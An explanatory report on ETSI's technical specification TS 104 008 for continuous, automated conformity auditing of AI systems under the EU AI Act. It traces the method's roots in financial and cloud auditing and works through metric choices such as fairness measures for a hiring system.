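# ETSI TS 104 008: continuous auditing of AI systems

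## What ETSI published and why

In January 2026 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published TS 104 008, a 44-page technical specification for checking whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system still meets the rules that apply to it. The checks run largely automatically and repeat for as long as the system is in use. ETSI calls the method Continuous Auditing-Based Conformity Assessment (CABCA). It presents CABCA mainly as a way to comply with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, but an organisation can also use it to check compliance with standards, contracts or its own policies.

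ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) is V1.1.1, the first published version. In a press release of 27 January, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that keep changing. The trade press had covered the document by the next day. Help Net Security wrote in *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* that security and risk teams often work from audit documents that describe how a system behaved months ago.

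### ETSI and its documents

ETSI is a not-for-profit association based in Sophia Antipolis, in the south of France. It has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including companies, universities, research institutions and governments. The EU recognises it as one of three European standards organisations, alongside CEN and CENELEC. ETSI produced the GSM standard for mobile phones and was a founding partner in the project that produced the 3G, 4G and 5G standards.

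ETSI's members decide what it standardises, and new work needs the support of at least four of them. TS 104 008 came from the Technical Committee for Methods for Testing and Specification, which has a working group on AI chaired by Jürgen Großmann. ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group* lists two earlier reports from the group, one on testing machine-learning systems and one on documenting them. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS reports in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* that it played a key role in the consortium that worked on the new specification. So the specification comes largely from people who test software, and its method treats compliance as far as possible as something to test.

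"TS" stands for technical specification. ETSI publishes several types of document, and the type indicates how much agreement is behind the text. Three types are relevant here.

| Type | Content | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report (TR) | Explanation only | The committee that drafted it |
| Technical specification (TS) | Requirements | The committee that drafted it |
| European standard (EN) | Requirements, which countries then adopt as national standards | National standards bodies, after a public enquiry and a weighted vote |

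According to ETSI's *Understanding standards*, a technical specification is the right choice when a document contains technical requirements and people need it quickly. Once the committee agrees on the draft, ETSI's secretariat edits the text and publishes it. The process for a European standard is much longer. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, national bodies consult in their own countries and submit a national position, the draft needs at least 71% of the weighted votes, and the committee must address any technical comments before publication. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of an EU law. TS 104 008 has been through none of these additional stages.

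ETSI chose this type of document partly for speed, but the format also suits a method that its developers expect to revise. In the September 2026 edition of its Directives, the organisation's rule book, ETSI (2026) directs committees working on emerging technologies to publish technical specifications until the provisions are stable, even where the subject would otherwise justify a European standard. A specification that later becomes a European standard keeps its serial number.

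Following TS 104 008 is voluntary, although its frequent use of "shall" can make it read like law. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement that a user has to meet in order to claim conformity with the document, "should" marks a recommendation, and "may" marks a permission. A company that claims conformity has to run an AI literacy programme for the staff concerned, for example, and name an owner for each system who has the authority to accept or reduce risks. It also has to identify known sources of uncertainty in its measurements, but putting a figure on that uncertainty is only a recommendation. A customer can write a standard into a purchase contract, and the contract then obliges the supplier to follow it.

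Some of the requirements in TS 104 008 would be hard to check. ETSI's *Writing World Class Standards*, a guide for people who draft such documents, advises that every requirement should be testable, at least in principle. The guide rejects an instruction that equipment respond "immediately" and replaces it with a limit of 30 milliseconds. TS 104 008 is looser in places. It requires an organisation to have a "deep and current understanding" of the requirements that apply to its systems and a "robust and reliable" infrastructure for monitoring them, but gives no criterion for either.

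The text of TS 104 008 also does not make clear whether a company must follow ETSI's *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025) to claim full conformity. TS 104 008 requires users to follow the structure and principles of the guidelines when they document the process, but it lists the guidelines among the references that users do not need for conformance. The guidelines are also a technical report, and ETSI does not allow requirements in technical reports.

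### Conformity assessment and systems that change

Conformity assessment determines whether a product, service or system meets specified requirements. EU product laws tend to state their essential requirements in very general terms. ETSI's drafting guide gives the example of a rule that equipment "shall not cause injury to the user". An engineer can't test a cordless telephone against that sentence alone, so a harmonised standard supplies the technical detail. The manufacturer checks the telephone against the standard and can then sell it throughout the EU. The check remains useful because the product stays much the same, and a telephone made in June has the same circuits as the one tested in January.

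An AI system may change after an audit. Its developers may retrain the model (the part of the system that has learned from data) or replace it with a newer one. Engineers may change the system's settings. The data it receives may also change, even if the software stays the same. An audit report that is accurate when the auditor signs it can therefore be out of date six months later.

ETSI gives an invented example of a company that forecasts demand for a large online shop. Its model learned from past sales and predicts the coming week's sales for thousands of products, and the shop orders stock accordingly. If a new fashion, a competitor's campaign or a change in the economy alters what customers buy, current sales no longer resemble the data the model learned from. This change, called data drift, makes the forecasts worse, and the shop ends up with too much of one product and none of another.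 An audit that begins only when the developer announces a new version would miss the problem, because the model itself has not changed.

The reasoning shows that a periodic audit can go out of date, but not that periodic audits usually do, or that they do so quickly enough to cause harm. TS 104 008 contains no case of a real product that passed an audit and later fell out of conformity, and no estimate of how often this happens. The rate presumably varies a great deal, since a model retrained weekly on new data has far more opportunity to stop matching its audit report than one that reads the same type of form for years. An organisation would need to know which kind of system it has when deciding how often to measure it.

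The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives the problem legal importance. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's approach as risk-based, with obligations that depend on the system's risk class. The main product requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or rates people's creditworthiness. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and must keep collecting and analysing data about its performance once it is in use (post-market monitoring). ETSI acknowledges that the Act does not prescribe the kind of continuous assessment described in its specification,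 but CABCA is one proposal for how a provider might meet these duties.

### The method and its principles

An organisation applies CABCA to one system at a time. It first gathers all the requirements, from laws, standards, contracts and internal policies, into a single document called the conformity specification. Next, it turns the requirements into metrics, each with a unit and a threshold, and sets up the measurements that produce the values. ETSI calls this step operationalization. Software then takes the measurements at planned intervals or after events such as the release of a new model, compares the results with the thresholds and produces a report. The system keeps its conformity status while the results stay within the thresholds, and otherwise loses it or receives a lower one. After a correction, the next round of measurement shows whether it worked.

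"Continuous" slightly overstates how often the checks run. ETSI's press release refers to detecting failures in real time, and some measurements could run that often. In the specification's two examples, however, one check runs weekly and the other daily, with an additional run whenever a new version goes into service. A weekly check may be enough for many purposes, but a system can be out of conformity for up to a week while its most recent report shows a pass.

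ETSI compares the procedure step by step with an ordinary audit under ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems. In an ordinary audit, people gather evidence over a limited period through interviews, observation and reading documents. They judge what the evidence shows, write a report, and return later to check whether the organisation has corrected the faults. CABCA keeps roughly the same order of work but uses software to collect the evidence and compare it with the requirements. Much of the human judgement moves to an earlier stage, because somebody has to decide what to measure and which values are acceptable before the first measurement runs. The software then applies those choices in every later cycle, even if the metric is a poor one.

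Three principles underlie the method:

- **Ongoing conformity.** The organisation maintains compliance throughout the life of the system and does not merely demonstrate it once. This is the direct answer to the problem of the audit that goes out of date.
- **Stakeholder trust.** Regulators, customers and others with an interest in the system should be able to see how the assessment works as well as what it found. They review and approve the plan for measurement before it takes effect, and again after any significant change to the system or its requirements. The regular reports go through a separate review.
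- **Adaptability.** The organisation can revise the scope and the metrics when the technology, the risks or the law change, without having to design a new method.

These principles come from the clause on principles. The introduction has a different list (stakeholder trust, adaptability and transparency), and the scope clause has another (independence, reliability, stakeholder trust and transparency). Only stakeholder trust is in all three. Some of this is probably untidy drafting, but the treatment of independence matters more. The scope clause lists it as a principle, and it appears again under "basic assumptions", where ETSI also calls it a fundamental requirement. Yet the method allows a provider to assess its own system, so independence cannot always mean judgement by an outside body.

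### What the document leaves out

TS 104 008 sets no required thresholds. Each organisation chooses its own, and has to justify each one by the system's intended use, operating context and risk class. The figures in the annex are illustrations. The specification also has no fixed list of metrics. Its binding clauses define only the qualities a metric needs, such as a precise meaning, a unit and a practical way of measuring it, although ETSI says in its press release that the specification defines the metrics for continuous auditing. The specification includes no test suite, and refers readers to the working group's earlier report on testing. It comes with no software, so users have to build or buy the tools that collect the evidence and compare it with the thresholds.

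TS 104 008 prescribes the procedure in some detail but leaves the level of performance to the user. There are good reasons for much of this. An error rate that is tolerable in a sales forecast could be unacceptable in a medical device, so a single number for both would be useless. ETSI expects harmonised standards to supply some of the detail, potentially including test methods and quantitative thresholds. Even so, the approach is close to the reverse of ETSI's usual advice to its drafters, which is to specify what a product has to achieve and leave the means to the manufacturer.

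Kuch and Kirmes, who both work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for assessing and certifying AI systems are largely in place, while the tools and metrics for testing them are still under development. On that view, the field needed tools and metrics more than it needed another procedure like TS 104 008. The specification gives providers and auditors a common way of organising measurements, but the measurements themselves have to come from somewhere else. Two companies with very similar products could follow it correctly, set different limits for the same kind of error, and both report that their systems conform. A customer choosing between them would have to compare the limits as well as the reports.

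## Where the method came from

CABCA draws on more than 30 years of work in financial auditing, cloud services and machine learning. Accountants began to automate parts of financial audits in the late 1980s. A European research project applied the idea to cloud services between 2017 and 2019, and two researchers involved in that work then adapted it to machine learning and took it to ETSI. In all three fields, deciding what to check proved harder than running the checks every day.

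### Continuous auditing in accounting

By the end of the 1980s, large companies kept many of their financial records in computer systems that left no paper trail. Their auditors still came once a year, often long after the transactions they were examining. In *Continuous Auditing* (2018), Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi trace the research on this problem to two papers, which proposed different ways of collecting audit evidence.

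The first paper was Groomer and Murthy's *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989, reprinted 2018). They built audit code into the programs that handled a company's data. While the programs ran, these embedded modules recorded information for an auditor to read later through a separate interface. They demonstrated the technique on a commercial database system.

The second was Vasarhelyi and Halper's *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted 2018), which described the Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS) that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the company's internal auditors. As Chan and colleagues explain, CPAS extracted figures from reports that AT&T's billing system already produced, without adding code to that system, because the CPAS developers did not want to interfere with its long and complicated development. The figures went into a database,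 and auditors examined them on screen alongside flowcharts of the billing process.

*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes the checks in more detail. CPAS took direct measurements, such as the number of bills due to go out, the number held up by serious data errors, and the total value of the bills issued. It also tested whether the figures were consistent with each other. The amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed the error checks, adjusted for any change in the value of invoices held back. Suppose invoices worth $10 million arrive in one day, $200,000 worth fail the checks, and the value held back rises by $100,000. The company should then bill $9.7 million. If the system reports $9.4 million, $300,000 is missing. CPAS raises an alarm if this gap is larger than the standard allows.

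The alarms had four levels. The lowest reported faults in the auditing system itself, the second went to operating managers, the third went to the auditor, and the highest warned top management of a serious crisis. Tests that auditors would normally perform once a year ran daily, and the auditors could concentrate on the exceptions. CABCA has the same basic structure of metrics, thresholds and regular measurements.

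Some of the difficulties CABCA faces also arose with CPAS. AT&T tried the prototype on two very large financial systems, and Vasarhelyi concluded that the approach probably cost more to set up than a traditional audit. He thought most organisations lacked the data and experience to set good alarm thresholds and would have to learn by running such a system. AT&T's auditors came to rely on the exception reports but asked the company to keep the original reports too, mainly for their traditional audits.

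Another problem was that, in traditional audit thinking, an auditor who monitors a process every day becomes part of its controls and is no longer independent of it. AT&T's managers also wanted the information that CPAS produced, so the company built them a parallel system using the same technology and many of the same checks.

Later work at Siemens suggests how much of an audit can be automated. Researchers built a tool to compare the control settings in the company's business software with an approved baseline every night, whereas the existing audit plan took 18 to 24 months to complete a cycle. Chan and colleagues' collection reports an estimate that 62% of the controls could arguably be written in a form that software could check. The audit plan also contained many qualitative questions, such as whether documentation existed for a particular system. The estimate comes from one division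 of one company with unusually formal controls, so a typical organisation might be able to automate less.

Sources differ on how widely companies adopted continuous auditing. Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, in *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018), cite a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding firms used some kind of continuous auditing technique. Chan and colleagues describe adoption as "nominal". Both may be right, since a firm that runs one automated check on its supplier payments could answer yes to the survey. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had studied empirically whether continuous auditing improves audit quality. The technique CABCA takes from accounting has therefore been tested, but there is little evidence of how much it improves audits.

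### Certifying cloud services

A company that moves its data to a cloud service gives up direct control over its security. It usually relies on a certificate from an outside auditor, who may not return for a year or more. Banks and hospitals in particular wanted more recent assurance. The EU-funded European Security Certification Framework project (EU-SEC), which ran from 2017 to 2019, tried to provide it. Fraunhofer FOKUS, the institute that later had a key role in TS 104 008, coordinated its ten partners.

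Security standards for cloud services consist of controls, which are requirements written for people to interpret. *Continuous auditing certification*, Knoblauch's 2019 white paper for the project, described how to break a control down into measurable objectives. Each objective concerns an attribute of the system, and a metric turns evidence about that attribute into a value. For example, a control might require a company to test its plans for keeping the business running in an emergency. Software can't assess that directly, but it can count how many times a month the company successfully restores its data from a backup.

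The white paper offered three models of certification. In the cheapest, which the project ranked lowest for assurance, the cloud company continuously assessed itself. The second combined continuous self-assessment with an ordinary certificate from an outside auditor. In the strongest, an independent auditing body controlled both the initial audit and the continuous checks. TS 104 008 also permits self-assessment.

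EU-SEC tested the strongest model in a banking pilot. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) gives the fullest account. The pilot covered two services for exchanging sensitive personal data between banks and regulators. One was an open-source storage system with an added tool for encrypting messages and documents, and a project partner supplied the other. The team selected some of the requirements that mattered to the bank and took the corresponding controls from the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue maintained by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

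Each service had an audit interface through which outside software could request evidence. A tool called Clouditor collected the evidence and assessed whether the services met their objectives. The first service ran on Amazon's cloud, so Clouditor also checked the servers and storage underneath it. The results went to the organisation acting as the certification body, which issued a certificate for the pilot.

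The pilot showed that one procedure could work for two differently built services and produce results that led to a certificate. Knoblauch and Großmann conclude that the pilot confirmed the method was technically applicable. Dangl (2020), in *Fabasoft in service of European information security*, calls the result a proof of concept. Fabasoft took part in the pilot, along with CaixaBank and the security firm Nixu.

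*The European Security Certification Framework*, the project's own summary in the European Commission's CORDIS database of research projects, went further and claimed that the pilot showed the framework covers the requirements of sectors that need high security, such as banking. That is hard to conclude from a selection of requirements and two services. Knoblauch and Großmann report no test of whether the software would catch deliberate faults, and no comparison with an ordinary audit of the same services. They also helped develop the method they describe.

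The Cloud Security Alliance, which had taken part in EU-SEC, set out to turn the idea into a working scheme called STAR Continuous. Pannetrat (2020) described the design in *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Certification* while the alliance was still building the scheme. A cloud company would first pass an ordinary audit and specify how often automated tools should check each objective, perhaps every four hours. An auditor would confirm that the objectives covered enough of the service and that the tools were trustworthy. The tools would then send their results to the alliance, which would list the service as compliant in a public registry.

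A company that reported a failure would have a fixed period to correct it before the alliance removed its entry from the registry. The same applied to a company that stopped reporting, so it could not keep its status by switching off the checks. The registry would not show which check had failed, since attackers might use the information.

Pannetrat considered choosing objectives one of the biggest challenges, because no guidance existed on how to translate controls into measurements. The alliance started a working group to write a shared catalogue of metrics.

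Two more EU-funded projects continued the work. MEDINA, which ended in October 2023, built prototype tools for a planned EU certification scheme for cloud services. CORDIS's *Security framework to achieve a continuous audit-based certification* lists the project's results, including software to manage issuing and withdrawing certificates and a catalogue of metrics. EMERALD followed in November 2023. CaixaBank, which took part again, put its budget at €4.7 million over three years.

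This method suits questions whose answers nobody has to interpret. *EMERALD* (Banse, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the EMERALD project's metrics, which checks the version of an encryption protocol that a service uses. The recommended minimum is version 1.2, and software can check the version number in the service's configuration every five minutes. By April 2025 the project had integrated early versions of its tools but was still preparing its pilots, according to CORDIS's *Evidence Management for Continuous Certification as a Service in the Cloud*.

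It is unclear whether any cloud scheme now issues continuous certificates as a regular service. These projects reported only one certificate, from the EU-SEC pilot. More than five years after that project ended, Banse and colleagues wrote that the demand for continuous certification had "not yet been definitively addressed". They also thought it unclear how cloud companies would technically achieve the highest level of the planned EU scheme.

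### Adapting the method to machine learning

Many companies now automate much of the work of building and updating machine-learning models, a practice called MLOps. Software prepares the data, trains a model, tests it and puts it into service, and the cycle can repeat whenever new data arrives. Each cycle leaves logs, settings and test results, which software can use as audit evidence.

In 2022 a research project called Industrial Machine Learning for Enterprises (IML4E) proposed that ETSI take up the method. Its partners came from Germany, Finland and Hungary and included Siemens and Software AG. Knoblauch and Großmann's *Continuous Auditing Based Certification for ML-enabled Systems* suggested five technical reports, including one on the certification scheme. ETSI eventually published the method as a technical specification instead.

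The proposal cited the pilot in cloud security as evidence that the method worked, but it also listed reasons why machine learning would be harder to audit. Training involves chance, so a second run may produce a different model. A model may give a wrong answer after a small, deliberate change to its input, and people often cannot fully explain its decisions. None of these problems arises when software checks the version of an encryption protocol, so the pilot's success was limited evidence that the method would work for machine learning.

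The 2023 paper by Knoblauch and Großmann contains the general design that TS 104 008 later developed. It has a manual set-up phase and an automated phase, and it divides the work among three parties:

- **The auditee** runs the machine-learning system. It identifies the risks, chooses requirements and metrics to deal with them, and writes the software that extracts the necessary values from its logs and other files.
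- **The auditing party** verifies the auditee's choices and the technical set-up before the automated phase begins. It then receives the evidence, compares the results with the thresholds and produces a report.
- **The certification body** sets the rules, evaluates the report and publishes the current status of the certificate in a registry.

Knoblauch and Großmann want outside parties because a company that judges its own system has a conflict of interest. If the auditee later changes the scope or the measuring software, the auditing party has to verify them again.

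The technical design separates the same duties into four layers, which the paper illustrates with an example. Suppose a business depends on the accuracy of its 20,000 customer records. It chooses "syntactic accuracy" as its metric, meaning the share of records that are complete and correctly formatted, and sets a threshold of 95%.

1. In the MLOps layer, on the auditee's premises, software loads the records and logs a warning for each one with missing information. It finds 700 faulty records, which leaves 19,300.
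2. The audit interface layer passes both totals to the auditing party, together with the raw logs.
3. In the audit layer, the auditing party's software divides 19,300 by 20,000. The result is 96.5%, which is above the threshold, and the software records a pass in its report.
4. In the certification layer, the certification body evaluates the report and updates the registry.

If a later cycle finds 1,300 faulty records, the result is 93.5% and the requirement fails. The certification body can then revoke the certificate.

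The metric is simple to calculate but covers only part of what the business needs. Knoblauch and Großmann quote an international standard that defines accuracy as how well data represents the actual value of something. If a customer moved house last year, their record may be complete and correctly formatted but have the wrong address, and the metric would still count it as correct. A company could therefore pass this check every day and still send a large share of its letters to the wrong place. An overall figure of 96.5% could also hide a problem if most of the 700 faulty records came from one country. The paper gives no reason for choosing 95% over 90% or 99%.

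The auditing party also needs a reason to trust the numbers, since the auditee's own computers produce them. The paper proposes sealing the measurement software and taking a digital fingerprint of it, so that the auditing party can detect changes.

The design's main attraction is that the model can keep changing. Knoblauch and Großmann contrast it with earlier work by Granlund and colleagues (2021), who selected a model automatically but then locked it so that people could verify the finished product. Under continuous certification, a company could retrain its model without making the product's certificate obsolete. That saves a lot of work, but the metrics then have to reveal any problem that human verifiers would have noticed.

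The paper's starting set of metrics covers the data, the model and the development process. The model metrics include fairness and robustness, which the paper defines only in general terms. The process metrics include how often the team releases a new model and how long it takes to restore the previous one. Knoblauch and Großmann consider the quality of a process a useful indicator of the quality of its product. This may hold for some faults, but a team can quickly and smoothly release models that discriminate against some of the people they assess.

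In 2023 the machine-learning version was at an early stage. The researchers had built a demonstration and tried extracting evidence from two common MLOps tools. A pilot using image recognition to maintain energy infrastructure was still only planned. The researchers also warned of significant limitations for federated learning, in which a model learns from data spread across many places, because the measurements would have to be spread out too.

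### Known limits and independent research

Knoblauch (2023) presented the method that November at an ETSI conference on automated testing, in a talk titled *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*. "Conformity assessment" had replaced "certification" in the title, and Knoblauch did not explain the change in the slides. A draft of the technical specification was in progress.

Knoblauch acknowledged that the method had limits. Part of the assessment was still manual. Turning requirements into measurements took expertise and could be subjective. Some aspects of a system affected its overall quality but could not be measured.

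The example in the talk shows how subjective the choices can be. A traffic management system uses AI to classify vehicles, and one of its targets is a 10% improvement in resilience against attacks. To measure that, somebody has to choose the attacks and a baseline for comparison. A team that picked weak attacks, or started from a very fragile model, could reach 10% without making the system safe. The figure depends much more on the people who set up the test than the minimum version of an encryption protocol does, although both look equally precise.

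Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), who were outside the group around ETSI, similarly wrote in *AuditMAI* that methods for continuous AI auditing were not yet mature. They drew on a 2022 study by Minkkinen and colleagues, which examined existing tools and frameworks with continuous auditing in mind. Most published procedures still relied on people to collect evidence by hand, and only a few offered ways to automate more of the work.

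Waltersdorfer and colleagues worked from two industrial projects in which organisations needed to audit AI systems. In one, a federal agency used machine learning to extract key information from environmental permits. In the other, several small companies stored their users' health data on a shared platform, where researchers could analyse it if the users consented. The team held workshops with the project partners to find out what an auditing tool would have to do.

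The partners needed help identifying the relevant evidence and flexible ways to collect it from different programs and file formats. They also wanted the collection to be automatic and the results easy for non-specialists to analyse. Existing MLOps tools could do much of the collecting, but were weaker at identifying what else an auditor might need and combining it with the usual technical records. Waltersdorfer and colleagues knew of no set of tools that met all four requirements.

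Their approach starts from the questions an auditor wants to answer. At the agency, one question was how the model's average confidence changed over time for each type of information. On the health platform, an auditor might ask whether the software had checked for consent while collecting the data, or which software libraries a particular study had used. The consent question could easily become an automated pass-or-fail check. The library question has no natural threshold, but the answer could be essential if someone later found a fault in one of the libraries. An audit that recorded only metrics and thresholds might not keep that information.

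Waltersdorfer and colleagues also describe a problem with taking metrics from existing tools. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, found that many popular fairness-auditing tools apply a rule of thumb from US employment law. Under that rule, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A European company using such a tool could measure its system accurately and repeatedly against a standard that does not apply to it.

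## Turning legal requirements into measurements

In CABCA, an organisation collects the requirements that apply to its AI system during scoping, then turns them into metrics and measurements during operationalization. At either stage, it can catch mistakes made before any measurement, such as a European company's choice to test its hiring software against a US rule of thumb.

### Scoping

Clause 7 of TS 104 008 allows the conformity specification to draw on almost any kind of rule, including laws, international and national standards, industry guidelines, internal policies, product certifications, military standards, agreements with vendors and ethical guidelines. The organisation selects the rules that apply to its system, merges them into one document and gives each requirement its own identifier.

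Where requirements conflict, binding law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy. Suppose the provider of a high-risk AI system has a policy of deleting system logs after 30 days. The AI Act requires the provider to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, so the Act overrides the policy.

This ranking has no rule for conflicts between two laws. For example, a company needs data on people's ethnicity to test a system for ethnic bias, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act makes a limited exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems, but the company has to find that exception in the legislation. The ranking also leaves out customer contracts and international standards that are not harmonised.

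A source also has to meet six criteria before it can enter the conformity specification:

- **Practicality.** The organisation can translate it into practical steps for managing risk and quality.
- **Coverage.** It covers the essential aspects of the quality goals, such as the essential requirements in EU law.
- **Credibility.** It has some recognition or authority in its industry.
- **Licensing.** It has explicit terms of use.
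- **Metrics.** It contains measurable parameters, or the organisation can derive them from it.
- **Auditability.** It contains elements that an auditor can check continuously.

ETSI says a source "should" meet these criteria but words each one with "shall", so it is unclear whether they are binding. Some also fit poorly with the list of acceptable sources. For example, the list includes internal policies, which would rarely be recognized outside the company.

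Legal requirements pose a more serious difficulty, because a company can leave out an industry guideline that yields no metrics, but it cannot leave out an article of the AI Act. The coverage criterion brings in the Act's essential requirements, while the criteria on metrics and auditability would exclude any that nobody can measure continuously. ETSI gives no instructions for resolving this conflict. The company can measure a proxy for the legal duty, or it can deal with the duty outside CABCA, in which case a "compliant" status covers less than the law does. The company has to state the scope of each assessment, but it does not have to list the legal duties it left out.

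### Operationalization

Clause 8 describes how an organisation turns the conformity specification into a working set of checks. The organisation starts with broad properties of the system, identifies what could go wrong under each one, and then adds detail until the checks are specific enough for software to run.

| Item | What it is | What it must have |
|---|---|---|
| Quality dimension | A broad property of the system | A link to the conformity specification and a scope that the organisation can break into parts |
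| Risk | A possible harm or breach under one dimension | A link to its source, and at least one requirement or action to reduce it |
| Requirement | A specific statement that an auditor can test | Clear wording, links to its risk and source, a frequency of evaluation and at least one metric |
| Metric | The quantity to check | A precise meaning, a unit and a justification for any threshold |
| Measurement | The procedure that produces the value | A method, automatic collection of results, a retention time for evidence and a list of known sources of uncertainty |

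Four dimensions are compulsory: avoidance of unwanted bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If the measuring tool contains AI, the organisation also has to assess the uncertainty this adds. For example, a company that uses one model to look for mistakes in another has to consider how often the checking model is wrong.

The organisation can also decide to accept a risk, which is then left out of the assessment. This is sensible for trivial risks, which don't need daily reports. But if the provider of a hiring system knows that it works less well for applicants over 60, the risk's owner can accept that too. The risk then gets no requirement or metric, so the system can pass every later check while older applicants continue to get worse results. Accepting the risk does not make those results lawful. A customer who reads only the assessment reports would have no reason to suspect a problem.

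### The operationalization specification

The organisation records these decisions in the operationalization specification. ETSI describes it as a single machine-readable source from which software also produces a version for people to read. The same file configures the automated checks. This is useful because auditors read the same threshold that the software applies. In many organisations the two would be stored separately, and someone could change one and forget the other.

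The file consists of linked records for the conformity specification, quality dimensions, requirements, metrics and measurements. In ETSI's examples, every record has the same five basic fields. "Name" identifies the record, "Comment" explains it, "ConfidentialityFlag" marks whether it is confidential, and "Assessor" gives the team responsible. "AssessmentInterface" gives the address of the relevant document, setting or program, and can also point to a supplier's own assessment results.

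Each type of record also has its own fields. A requirement has a "Frequency", such as weekly and at every deployment. A metric has a unit and a threshold. A measurement has a method, a list of input files and the number of days the organisation will keep the evidence. The records refer to each other by name, so an auditor can trace a failed measurement back to an article of law.

ETSI does not prescribe a file format or a complete list of fields for this structure, so one company's file may not work with another company's tools. The example records have no field for the justification of a threshold or the uncertainty of a measurement, although the specification requires both. The examples also have no record for risks, even though clause 10 requires a traceable link from each result through the risks to the original requirement. An organisation can add all of these, but if it only copies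 the examples, its file will not show the risks it has accepted.

### A hiring system and gender bias

ETSI mentions a hiring system free from gender bias as an example of a requirement that stems from universal principles, but does not work out how to measure it. The records might look like this:

| Record | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Conformity specification | The AI Act and EU equality law: no discrimination against applicants because of their gender |
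| Quality dimension | Avoidance of unwanted bias |
| Risk | The software passes over suitable women |
| Requirement | Women and men have a fair chance of reaching the shortlist; check weekly and at every deployment |
| Metric | To be chosen |
| Measurement | Compare the shortlisting results for women and men |

Each step is reasonable, but "a fair chance" still has several possible meanings. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines two common metrics that would fit:

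- **Disparate impact ratio** = the share of women shortlisted ÷ the share of men shortlisted. A ratio below 0.80 fails the US four-fifths rule.
- **Equal opportunity difference** = the share of suitable women shortlisted − the share of suitable men shortlisted. Zero means that suitable women and men have the same chance.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and experienced recruiters consider 100 of the men and 60 of the women suitable. The company tries three versions of its software. Each version shortlists 80 men, all of them suitable. The company sets a threshold of 0.80 for the ratio and allows a difference of up to 5 percentage points in equal opportunity.

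| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women shortlisted | 48, all suitable | 80, of whom 42 suitable | 80, of whom 48 suitable |
| Disparate impact ratio | 24% ÷ 40% = 0.60 (fail) | 40% ÷ 40% = 1.00 (pass) | 40% ÷ 40% = 1.00 (pass) |
| Equal opportunity difference | 80% − 80% = 0 (pass) | 70% − 80% = −10 points (fail) | 80% − 80% = 0 (pass) |

Versions A and B each pass one of the two metrics and fail the other. Version C passes both, but it shortlists 32 of the 140 unsuitable women and none of the 100 unsuitable men. It would fail a stricter metric called equalized odds, which also compares how often the software wrongly selects people from each group.

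Either metric is defensible. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that equal opportunity takes the true outcome into account and so does not penalise software for a legitimate difference between the groups. But it needs a reliable judgement of who is suitable. If the recruiters underrated women, some good candidates are missing from the 60, and version A only appears to treat women fairly. The disparate impact ratio ignores suitability, which avoids this problem but means it cannot distinguish discrimination from a real difference in qualifications. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) uses a compromise, conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates among candidates with similar qualifications.

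ETSI's requirement for a high degree of automation probably gives companies a reason to choose the disparate impact ratio, although none of its criteria identify any of these metrics as fairer. Software can calculate the ratio from its own logs every week if it has data on the applicants' gender. Measuring equal opportunity also requires someone to judge whether the rejected applicants were suitable. A company could easily end up using the disparate impact ratio because it is cheaper to automate.

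An audit of a real hiring system shows how much the findings depend on the choice of comparison. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses another company's software to search for and shortlist candidates. Overall results for women and men were statistically indistinguishable, but large differences appeared when the audit separated the results by salary level, age group and gender identity. The gender gap in shortlisting also changed over time, from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. This change supports repeated measurement, but a weekly check of the overall figures for women and men would have missed the other differences.

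### Whether any requirement can become a metric

CABCA depends on ETSI's assumption in clause 5 that an organisation can interpret the selected laws, standards and ethical guidelines consistently, and translate them into metrics and tests, for any type of AI system. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) give a good reason to try. Their paper, *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, analysed the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act and called for lawmakers to translate its vague concepts into verifiable criteria. They argued that an audit needs a realistic benchmark, and that companies are likely to treat a rule they cannot put into practice as a box-ticking exercise.

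One example from Mökander and colleagues was the proposed AI Act's requirement that training and testing data be complete and free of errors, which few large datasets could meet. The final Act asks for this only "to the best extent possible", which is more realistic but harder to turn into a threshold. They also objected that the proposal required companies to keep logs for an "appropriate" period without specifying its length. Because a retention period is already a quantity, lawmakers could fix this by adding a six-month minimum to the final Act.

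ETSI cites the paper in support of CABCA but proposes a different solution. Mökander and colleagues wanted more guidance from the law and industry standards, while CABCA gives providers a procedure for writing the criteria themselves.

Providers face difficult choices even with accuracy, which looks like the easiest requirement to measure. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 2 in every 1,000 users of such an app have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate, even though it misses every case.

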